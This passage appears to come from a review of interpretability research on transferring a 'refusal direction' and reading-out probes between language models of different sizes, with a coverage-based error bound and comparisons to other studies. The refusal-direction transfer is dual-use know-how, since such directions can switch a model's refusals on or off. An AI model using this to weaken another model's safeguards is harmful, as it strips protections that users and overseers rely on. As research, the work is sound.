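Random directions recovered at most 1%, so the effect was specific to the transferred tool. With enough relevant prompts, model size made little difference. A refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter model recovered 101% in a 70-billion-parameter model, and transfer in the opposite direction recovered 96%. An earlier study had reported that transferring tools between different model designs works less well below about 1.7 billion parameters, but the two smallest models here recovered 97% and 102%.

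Armstrong and colleagues explain the results by how well the prompts cover the activity that the tool uses. Their coverage score c runs from 0 to 1 and requires no labels from the second model. If the two models correspond linearly in the covered region, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the model's own tool satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. At κ = 1, the ordinary questions, with a coverage of 0.88, allow an error of up to 28 degrees. Adding the harmful and harmless requests raises coverage to 0.995 and cuts this to 6 degrees. In the experiments, refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

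This result is compatible with the finding about model organisms, because Szablewski and colleagues changed how a behaviour was introduced into a model, while Armstrong and colleagues transferred tools between models for abilities the models already had from their ordinary development. It also fits Trott's distinction between having the same function and having the same location, since the tools worked only after a map translated one model's coordinates into the other's.

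Armstrong and colleagues transferred only simple directions and did not test whether circuits or sparse autoencoder features also transfer. Only the refusal direction changed the models' behaviour, while the other two were used to read information out. Transferring the refusal direction saves no work, because one could build an equally good direction in the second model from the same 32 requests. But the transferred direction works, which is evidence that the models have a corresponding mechanism.

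The smallest model in the study is also very different from a small controlled network. It has about 60,000 times as many parameters as the 784-20-10 digit classifier and does a different kind of task. By comparison, the largest model in the study has about 70 times as many parameters as the smallest.
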